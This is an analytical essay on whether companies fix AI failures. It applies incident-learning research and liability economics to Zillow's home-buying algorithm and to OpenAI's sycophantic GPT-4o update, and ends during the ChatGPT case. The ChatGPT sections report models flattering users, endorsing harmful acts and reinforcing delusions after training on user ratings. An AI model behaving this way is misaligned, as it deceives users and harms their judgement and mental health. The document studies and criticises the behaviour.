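# Do companies fix their AI failures? Deployer incentives and learning from mistakes

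## What it takes for an AI failure to be corrected

Most technologies that people now trust became safer after they went on sale. Manufacturers released a product, saw where it failed, changed it and checked that the change had worked. Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become safe through the same cycle, called iterative correction.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has turned the expectation into a policy. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to think that very capable AI would arrive in one jump. It therefore treated its early systems with more caution than their power seemed to call for, and at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, each with lessons for the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

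People disagree about whether those lessons will carry over. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, which would leave time to learn. The blogger TheZvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns that precautions that work for one model can fail for the next. Either way, someone has to correct the failure. A user who gets a bad answer cannot retrain the model, and a patient with a wrong risk score cannot switch off the scoring. The organisation running the system can do both, if it notices the failure and has some reason to care.

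### Who runs the system and who gets hurt

The developer of an AI system is the organisation that builds it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use on people. One organisation can be both, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. But when a hospital buys a risk score from a software firm, the hospital is the deployer and the firm is the developer. This split can make failures harder to correct, because the firm that could change the model never meets the patients, and the hospital may not be able to examine the model's workings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that laws and standards mostly make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI responsible for monitoring it, even though the signs of trouble are often scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and other firms' applications, so that no single organisation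 sees them all.

AI failures can hurt a much wider group than the people who pay for the product. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI incident includes injury to individuals or groups, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human and labour rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The deployer's incentive to correct a failure depends mainly on whether the victims are its customers.

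Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates the difference with a product that costs 10 to make and, without precautions, has a 9% chance of causing a loss of 100. Spending 2 more on care lowers the chance to 3%. If the buyers bear the risk and know the odds, they add the expected loss to the price, so the careless maker's product costs them 10 + 9 = 19 and the careful maker's costs them 12 + 3 = 15. The careless maker loses its customers without any court action. If buyers cannot tell the two products apart, they won't pay extra for the safer one, and without legal liability no maker spends the 2. The same is true when the victims are strangers, such as people living beside a road where a petrol tanker explodes, because they aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere.

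An AI failure can cause external harm, meaning harm to people other than the deployer. The deployer loses nothing from this harm unless the law or customers make it pay. Whether they can depends a good deal on whether the failure is visible, meaning that users, the press or regulators can notice it and trace it to the deployer without inside data. A chatbot that insults its users is a visible failure within the hour, but a loan model that turns down slightly too many applicants from one district is not, because each applicant sees only one refusal and has nothing to compare it with.

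### Six steps from failure to fix

Industries with a longer history of accidents have learned to treat correction as a series of separate steps. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from the European safety association ESReDA, warns that organisations find it harder to learn from incidents than people sometimes assume. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) divides the process into 11 steps, from the first report of an incident to the evaluation of the remedy. Six steps are enough for AI failures. Each is followed by an invented example of one way it can go wrong.

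1. Someone notices the failure. (A hiring filter rejects good applicants, who never learn that software made the decision.)
2. Someone traces it to the system. (A clinic sees more missed diagnoses and blames a staff shortage, because it kept no logs of what the software advised.)
3. The deployer decides to act. (A bank learns that its chatbot understates fees, and also that the understated fees bring in customers.)
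4. The deployer finds a change that deals with the fault. (Engineers block the one phrase that got into the newspapers, and paraphrases of it still get through.)
5. The deployer checks that the change worked. (The team ships the patch, closes the ticket and never measures the error rate again.)
6. The deployer keeps the change in place. (A year later a new team removes a slow filter without knowing why anyone put it there.)

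Each step depends on the one before it, so the share of failures that end in a lasting fix is the product of the success rates at every step. Drupsteen and colleagues calculated what they call learning potential the same way, from the share of work done properly at each stage. An organisation that gets each of the six steps right 90% of the time will end up with a lasting fix for about 53% of its failures, and one that manages 80% will do so for about 26%.

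Drupsteen and colleagues also asked Dutch safety professionals where their own organisations fell short, and received 303 usable answers from seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. The answers pointed to a particular weakness in the evaluation stage, when an organisation checks whether it carried out its remedy and whether the remedy worked. This result is only suggestive, because it rests on safety staff's opinions of their employers and only about 30% of the people approached replied. It is consistent with *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents*, which says that most building accidents closely resemble earlier ones, as one would expect if firms investigate and then fail to follow through.

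With AI, correction can fail earlier, because the deployer doesn't notice the failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. These were faults in the providers' own running services, where one would expect monitoring to be at its best. When a harm is spread thinly over many people, the deployer may receive no signal, and detection then depends on the victims reporting it. Near misses also go mostly uncounted. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has already happened, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

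Investigators can trace a failure to its cause only if someone kept records beforehand. For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools with little human direction, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Without these, an investigator may know that something went wrong but be unable to tell whether the cause was in the design, the setting or the task.

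Knowing the cause does not guarantee that anyone acts. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* surveyed health-care workers, and 52 of those who had filed incident reports described shortcomings in what happened next. Their most common complaint was that reports rarely led to concrete changes. These 52 were the dissatisfied respondents, so their answers do not show how often reports lead to change overall. Organisations that do act sometimes choose a worse remedy because they have little time to weigh alternatives just after an incident, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety.

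### When fixing pays

Five of the six steps depend largely on skill, records and attention. The decision to act is different, because a deployer can understand a failure and still choose not to fix it. A standard economic model of such choices comes from the study of crime. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, offenders can have the same motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. Leaving a faulty AI system in service is often not an offence, but the choice has a similar structure.

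*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) applies this kind of reasoning to accidents. It is best for society if an injurer weighs the whole harm, *h*, when deciding how careful to be. A purely self-interested injurer weighs only *q* times *h*, where *q* is the chance that the victims sue, or *q* times *y* if the harm exceeds the injurer's total assets, *y*. Shavell gives two reasons why *q* may be well below 1, and both are common with AI: the harm may be hard to trace to its source, or it may be so dispersed that nobody sues.

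A simple rule for the deployer's decision follows from this. The deployer gains by fixing a failure when

*q* × *L* + *M* > *C* + *R*

Here *q* is the chance that someone traces the harm to the deployer and makes it pay, *L* is the penalty it would then pay, and *M* is the deployer's own losses from the failure, including lost customers. The cost of the fix is *C*, the engineering expense, plus *R*, the revenue or growth the deployer gives up by making it. *R* is easy to overlook and can be much larger than *C*, for instance when the faulty feature is also what keeps people using the product.

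Suppose a company has *L* = $50m, *M* = $1m, *C* = $2m and *R* = $10m, so the fix costs $12m. If the chance of being held to account is 10%, leaving the failure alone costs the company an expected $6m ($5m in penalties plus $1m of its own losses), which is less than the cost of the fix. At 40%, the expected cost rises to $21m ($20m plus $1m), and fixing is much cheaper. The two options cost the same at 22%. The harm is the same at each probability. If the penalty equals the damage done to outsiders, then at 10% the company rationally declines to spend $12m to prevent $50m of harm.

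If the fix cost no revenue, the right-hand side would drop to $2m and the company would act even at *q* = 10%. A larger penalty could also make it act, but at *q* = 10% the penalty would have to exceed $110m, and a company worth $80m could not pay that, which is Shavell's point about assets.

The rule treats a 10% chance of paying $50m as the same thing as a certain bill for $5m, but real decision-makers may not. A cautious firm will fear the gamble more. Becker, however, noted a widespread belief among judges that offenders respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, and showed that this would mean offenders like risk. If some companies also like risk, raising *q* would do more to get failures corrected than raising *L*.

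This model is a way to interpret the cases, and it does not assume that executives make the calculation themselves. It leaves out conscience, pressure from staff, and professional norms. Staff may refuse to work on a product or resign over it, and if they talk to a reporter, they also raise *q*. A doctor or an engineer may insist on a correction because the job requires it. Becker's own model allowed for such factors through a catch-all variable that included a person's willingness to break the law.

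Companies also get the numbers wrong. Shavell extended his model to injurers who misjudge the risk, and found that those who underestimate it take even less care than a low *q* alone would predict, while those who overestimate it take more. After a scandal, a firm may greatly overestimate *q* and fix things it would have left alone with an accurate estimate. A firm that expects never to pay for a harm also has little reason to spend money looking for it, so a low *q* can keep the firm from noticing the harm and ever deciding whether to fix its cause.

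The rule can also explain any outcome if one picks the numbers afterwards, since one can always suppose that *M* was large when a company fixed something and that *R* was large when it did not. The rule is therefore useful only where there is evidence about its terms that is independent of the outcome, such as published losses, a fine, a measured fall in usage, or internal documents written before the decision.

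### Seven cases

The next seven cases differ in the terms of the rule and in their outcomes. Some deployers corrected the failure within days, while other failures lasted for years. The cases range from a home-buying programme at Zillow, an American property company, which bore the losses itself, to a UnitedHealth tool for predicting nursing-home stays, where errors can save the deployer money. Between these are an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, commercial face-analysis software, a pair of hospital algorithms treated as one case, and scam advertising at Meta. The most recent case concerns AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026.

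All seven left enough public evidence for an outsider to follow at least part of the chain. A failure that nobody noticed leaves no such evidence, so the selection is biased towards failures that got through at least the first step. Well-known companies are also over-represented.

In each case, it matters who noticed the failure, how long that took, who bore the harm, what penalty the deployer faced, and what the fix cost in engineering and lost revenue. It also matters what the deployer did, whether anyone checked the result, and whether the change lasted. Companies seldom publish *q* or *R*, so the best available estimate of each will often be "high" or "low", with reasons.

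## Zillow's home-buying programme: the deployer bore the loss itself

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. For most of its history it earned money from advertising and from referring buyers to estate agents. In April 2018, with growth slowing, it announced that it would also buy and resell houses. The new business, Zillow Offers, was an "instant buyer", or iBuyer. An owner asked for a price, and Zillow made a cash offer that relied heavily on a computer forecast of the house's value. If the owner accepted, Zillow repaired the house and put it back on the market. Zillow developed and deployed the forecasting system and bought the houses itself, so it paid for any overestimate.

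Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in 2019, set a goal for the programme of $20bn in revenue within five years and 5,000 homes a month. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to figures that Michigan Public (2021) took from the company's disclosures. On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the programme.

In its results that day, Zillow (2021) wrote down its stock of houses by about $304m because it had bought homes during the quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240m to $265m of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to finish buying, which would bring the total to between $544m and $569m. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. That was roughly 1,600 to 2,000 jobs, as Michigan Public put the workforce at more than 6,400 people and The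 Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put it at roughly 8,000.

### How a pricing error became a loss

An iBuyer starts with the resale price it expects, subtracts the cost of repairs, the cost of owning the house in the meantime and a margin, and offers the owner what is left. Because the resale happens months later, its model has to predict how prices will change as well as what the house is worth today.

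Suppose prices are rising by 1% a month and a house takes four months to repair and sell. A house worth $400,000 today should then sell for about $416,000. If Zillow counts on that increase and prices stay flat, it gets $16,000 less than it expected, even if it judged the house itself correctly. The same error affects every house bought on that assumption. The $400,000 figure is realistic, since the Inquirer reported that Zillow was marketing about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8bn, which averages about $400,000 each.

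Errors in valuing individual houses seem less dangerous because they should cancel out. A GeekWire commentary puts the average accuracy of the Zestimate, Zillow's published estimate of home values, at roughly 96%. A 4% error on a $400,000 house is $16,000. If Zillow bought every house at its estimated value, it would overpay for some, underpay for others, and roughly break even.

But Zillow could buy only from owners who accepted its offers. Owners know about the damp in the basement and the noise from the road, and they can ask an agent for a second opinion, so they tend to refuse offers that are too low and accept ones that are too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

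In a hypothetical example, five houses would each resell for $400,000. The model values them at $360,000, $380,000, $400,000, $420,000 and $440,000, so its average valuation is correct. Zillow offers each owner the model's figure, and each owner accepts any offer of at least $400,000. Zillow therefore buys three houses at an average price of $420,000 and loses an average of $20,000 per house before repairs. The table shows the results if Zillow lowers or raises all five offers by the same amount.

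| Change to every offer | Houses bought | Average price paid | Loss per house | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 lower | 1 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $20,000 lower | 2 | $410,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| None | 3 | $420,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| $20,000 higher | 4 | $430,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |

Raising the offers by $20,000 wins one more house and doubles the total loss.

An iBuyer can still make money, because some owners will take less in return for a quick and certain sale. Suppose all five owners would give up $20,000 for that convenience. If the iBuyer offered $40,000 below the model's figures, it would buy two houses at an average of $390,000 and gain an average of $10,000 on each before costs. If it offered the model's own figures, it would buy four houses and lose an average of $10,000 on each. The business can therefore work only if the buyer is willing to have most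 of its offers refused.

The GeekWire commentary points out that Zillow's team could test its model against past house sales. Such a test would measure the model's average error but could easily miss the winner's curse, because the owners in the historical data were not choosing whether to accept Zillow's offer.

### Pressure to buy more

Early in 2021 Zillow's model was making the opposite mistake, setting offers too low because house prices were rising so fast. Owners turned the offers down, and Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, well short of its internal target. It was falling behind Opendoor, its largest rival.

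Accounts of Zillow's response come mainly from press investigations that interviewed current and former staff, including the Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021). Shareholders later sued, and the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* filed by the lead plaintiff (Jaeger, 2022) quotes the Journal's reporting at length. A senior vice president told colleagues that the shortfall was "code red". Managers then began a plan that staff knew as Project Ketchup, apparently a pun on catching up with Opendoor. Zillow coded automatic additions into its pricing system, and one of them, the "gross pricing overlay", could raise an offer by as much as 7%.

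Purchases doubled to 3,805 in the second quarter and then more than doubled again. An employee in southern California told Business Insider, as reported by the property news service Inman (2021), that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer. Executives had wanted 50% to 60%. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said. In a business exposed to the winner's curse, a jump in the acceptance rate is a sign that offers are too high. Some staff warned that Zillow was overpaying, according to the Journal, but managers mostly did not address the concerns or replied that the model was working as intended.

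These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, and Jaeger's lawyers wrote the complaint to win a case. But two news organisations reported the same plan within about a week of each other, and the complaint adds evidence from former employees. Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition includes an appeal ruling that records Zillow's argument that it did not reveal its manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021. Zillow was arguing about timing and denies fraud, but its argument lends the accounts some support because it is hard to make sense of unless the overlays existed.

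The overlays could explain a large part of the $304m write-down, which comes to about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes bought in the third quarter. A full 7% addition to a $400,000 offer is $28,000. Not every offer got the maximum, but if the average addition was half that, the overlays would account for a little under half of the write-down. This estimate may be too low, because it doesn't account for the houses that Zillow would never have bought at the unadjusted price.

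Zillow also tried to raise its offers by spending less on repairs, since it deducted the estimated repair bill from what it paid the owner. It cut the amount of work on each house and the rates it paid contractors. Many contractors then turned its jobs down, and houses sat empty waiting for repairs. Business Insider put the average cost of holding a house at about $225 a day, or about $20,000 over three months, which is 5% of the value of a $400,000 house.

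### A bad forecast or a bad business?

Barton blamed forecasting, saying that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The company also gave shareholders a second reason, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. It said Zillow Offers would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, and reaching that scale would take too much capital, make earnings too volatile and bring too low a return. On this view, the whole business was unsound, and a better algorithm would only have delayed its closure.

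The financial accounts give this explanation some support. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $254m before tax in the first nine months of 2020 and another $118m in the first half of 2021, before the disastrous third quarter. Good forecasts also would not have solved the problem of finding contractors to repair the houses.

Opendoor is the natural comparison because it ran the same kind of business in the same cities. Its margins in Phoenix were shrinking too, but the property analyst Mike DelPrete found in the autumn of 2021 that it was still selling houses there for more than it had paid. In Atlanta, Opendoor was listing homes at 6.5% above the purchase price, compared with 1.3% for Zillow. On a $400,000 house, 1.3% is $5,200, which would cover about 23 days of Zillow's holding costs, with nothing left for other costs.

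So a weak business model cannot explain why Zillow did so much worse than its rival Opendoor in the same months. Opendoor's results aren't clear evidence that pricing algorithms work, though. In January 2026 a judge gave final approval to a $39m settlement of claims that Opendoor had misled investors about its algorithm (Bloomberg Law, *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod*, 2026).

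The two explanations are probably connected. Zillow needed to buy a great many houses to cover its costs, but because of the winner's curse it could do so only by overpaying. Cautious offers would have protected the margin on each house but left the programme too small. The model's inaccuracy made this conflict worse, and management chose volume over margin. Commercial pressure therefore helped to cause the failure, even though Zillow stood to lose more from it than anyone else.

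### The accounts force a decision

Outsiders could see some of the problem before Zillow admitted it, because they could compare its purchase prices with its asking prices. On 4 October 2021 analysts at RBC Capital Markets warned that Zillow had overpaid for many homes in Phoenix. On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow was pausing new purchases for the rest of the year, which the company attributed to a shortage of labour and a backlog of repairs. Two weeks later KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that most of the homes it had examined were on sale for less than Zillow had paid. The closure followed within days. Fortune (2021) then described a Bank of America study of more than 300 Zillow listings that also found signs of overpaying.

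Zillow closed the programme 29 days after RBC's warning and about seven months after the overlays began in the spring. That is fast for a company abandoning its main plan for growth. The segment had brought in $1.2bn of the quarter's $1.7bn in revenue, but it had made a pre-tax loss of $422m. In the terms of the decision rule, *M* was enormous and *R*, the worthwhile business given up, was probably close to zero. Zillow acted without a regulator having to intervene or a victim having to prove anything.

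Zillow employees noticed that the company was overpaying for houses months before it acted, and on 5 August executives were still telling investors that the pricing models had improved. While prices kept rising, a house bought for too much could still look like a sound asset. The overpayment became a loss in the accounts only when Zillow lowered its estimate of the house's sale price. Having its own money at stake made Zillow respond to the loss, but did much less to make it heed its employees' warnings.

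The penalty came far too late to influence the closure. Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, that the company agreed to pay shareholders that sum in October 2026, after the Supreme Court had declined to hear its appeal. Zillow admitted no wrongdoing, and insurance would cover about $48m of the settlement, which still needed a judge's approval. The lawsuit concerned what executives had told investors about the programme. Overpaying for houses is not an offence, and the homeowners who received too much had no reason to complain. Outside the company's management, the people who lost were shareholders, contractors and the employees whose jobs were cut.

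### Withdrawal instead of repair

Zillow could have removed the overlays, lowered its offers and limited the number of houses it held while it worked on the forecast, but it chose to leave the business. Withdrawal is a form of correction with practical advantages over repair. The deployer does not have to find and test a fix, and no patched system remains that could revert to its old behaviour.

Even so, Zillow could not stop the losses at once. When it closed the programme, it held about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy some 8,200 more, according to Journal figures cited by the property trade publication RISMedia (2021). By 2 December, Zillow had sold or agreed terms for more than half of the homes it expected to resell.

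Withdrawal was also easier for Zillow than it would be for many deployers. Its websites and related services earned $130m before tax in the same quarter, and it held $3.2bn in cash and investments. Opendoor, which was built around buying houses, had no comparable business to fall back on. A firm in that position has much more reason to keep a faulty system running and hope to fix it.

The main drawback of withdrawing is that the deployer learns less. Nobody found out whether Zillow's forecasts would have been good enough without the overlays, or whether a smaller, more cautious programme could have covered its costs. But the decision has lasted. The revenue figures that Zillow (2026) highlighted for the third quarter of 2026 cover services for home sales, mortgages and rentals, and include nothing from reselling its own houses.

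## ChatGPT's flattering update: withdrawn in days, with the tendency left in place

Zillow's overpayments eventually became losses in its own accounts. OpenAI had no such signal in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT that its test users preferred to the old one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the version it restored was also sycophantic and remained the default for more than three months.

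OpenAI's own users, about 500 million a week at the time, were the most exposed. But in Shavell's account, a careless maker loses its customers only if they know about the risk, and many of ChatGPT's users took the flattery for good advice.

### Five days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced the flattery without retraining the model by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

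Users had complained from the start. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes one who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, the updated model encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI acknowledged a possible risk to users' mental health.

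OpenAI could act quickly because the failure was highly visible and easy to fix. Anyone could prompt the flattery with a silly question and post the answer online. The previous version of the model was still available, so engineers could restore it before they understood the fault. In the decision rule, *C* was tiny, and *M* was growing by the hour as the company's most vocal users mocked its main product.

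### How ratings taught the model to flatter

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how heavily OpenAI weights each signal.

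The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so ratings are a poor proxy for quality when the best answer is unwelcome. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

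An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. The flattering answer wins once ratings make up more than a third of the total, and at 40% it leads by 0.72 to 0.68.

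OpenAI also said that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own. In the example, raising the share of ratings from 20% to 30% would leave the frank answer ahead. A second change of the same size would look just as harmless if engineers tested it separately, but together the two would raise the share to 40%, and the model would learn to flatter. The real update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

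### The launch decision

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on trials by its own experts, followed by an A/B test with a small number of users. None of the formal evaluations it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, even though the company discouraged it in the public rulebook for its models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a rival developer, built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

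The update did well in the A/B test, which recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. All of these measure approval in some form. If training on users' approval has made a model flattering, the model will also score well on a test of users' approval, so the result was poor evidence that the training had gone well. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that testers preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

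Members of a team called Model Behavior, who talked to the model at length, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. If the newspaper's sources are right, staff had identified the fault by name before the launch. In both accounts, the company gave good numbers more weight than the testers' unease. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call". As at Zillow, some employees spotted the problem early, but managers relied on figures that looked healthy.

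OpenAI promised to change its process as well as the model. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let poor behaviour block a launch even when A/B results were good, and announce even small updates. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but would do less for someone the chatbot has convinced he is a mathematical genius, since he may stay satisfied for months.

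### What the rollback restored

The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Responding to complaints about HH, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

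OpenAI corrected the part of the problem that the public had noticed by withdrawing HH, but it kept GG. The two possible rollbacks differ mainly in *R*. Withdrawing HH meant giving up an update that was a few days old and already an embarrassment. Withdrawing GG would have removed a milder fault that far fewer users had complained about, but it would also have made ChatGPT worse at things they valued.

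GG was the default until OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August, although the company may have improved GG before then. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions several changes that reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy over time but gives little detail.

Signs of a deeper problem appeared before HH existed. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the team that investigated misuse was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and OpenAI was not yet scanning conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A delusion, which can grow for weeks in one person's private account, is also harder to notice than a silly compliment about a café.

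Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases collected by reporters cannot show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT. After August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million. That estimate is hard to interpret without a matching figure for GPT-4o or for people who don't use chatbots, but the analysis shows that OpenAI could look for this kind of harm once it decided to.

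### Why users reward the failure

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the problem underlying HH is much more general than one accident of badly chosen weights. They studied whether models endorse what a user has done or plans to do, which matters more for personal advice than whether models agree with the user about facts.

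The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault, and the researchers chose posts whose writers had been voted at fault. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A language model then judged whether each reply endorsed the user's action, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of human raters.

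On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of the advice requests, so the models endorsed it in about 88% if the 49% is a gap in percentage points, or about 58% if it is a relative increase. The paper's chart suggests the first reading, because it labels each model with its difference from the human baseline. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

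The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined a quarrel where most people would say they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed their ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

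| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
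| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return. But they became worse at judging their own conduct. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

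These results explain why a company can profit from keeping a sycophantic model. People who get bad but flattering advice are likely to think the adviser unusually good, whereas a driver whose brakes fail knows the car is bad. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Few customers will leave over a fault they are unlikely to notice, so *M* stays low. Fixing it would lose some return visits, so *R* is positive. Some of the harm is also external, because the friend who never gets an apology may not be a customer.

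In the first experiment, agreement attracted people, but tone had no significant effect on their intention to return, whether replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. This gives a company little reason to expect that making a frank model friendlier would keep these users.

The study was limited to people living in the United States and to what they said they would do after one exchange. Its non-sycophantic replies actively disapproved of the user, so the experiments compared flattery with criticism. A tactful model that asked good questions might lose fewer users. The HH test recorded whether real users came back, and its result agrees with the study's, though the public knows it only through anonymous employees. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. That is harder to establish, because OpenAI's next model was less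 sycophantic.

### A safer model that users found cold

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October the charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that emerged over long conversations. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises. They had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, so they were not fully independent.

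*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of both models, reached a similar conclusion. A third model played the user in 20-turn conversations that began from 14 openings, ten of which involved mania, psychosis or conspiracy theories. The researchers ran the full set on each model through both the ordinary chat interface and the interface for software developers, and two people graded each of the 1,120 turns. In the chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and did less to escalate or reinforce delusions, but it still did so substantially. The researchers also tested one developer version twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely. An outside audit can therefore go out of date within two months without the auditors knowing.

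So OpenAI did improve the model despite the incentive to keep users happy. Users soon complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make the chatbot friendlier again. Customers could choose among personalities, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

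That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he had told staff OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Suppose that 400 million people used ChatGPT each day. The goal would mean adding 20 million more. A correction that made 1% of existing users leave would lose 4 million, or a fifth of the planned growth. The reported memo contained no request to bring back flattery. But under a target like this, any users lost to further corrections would count against the team responsible for growth.

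OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People do return to useful tools, but they also return to flattering ones, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between the two. In an earlier study, researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. They found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Still, a company that judged its product by usage alone would count these heavy users as successes.

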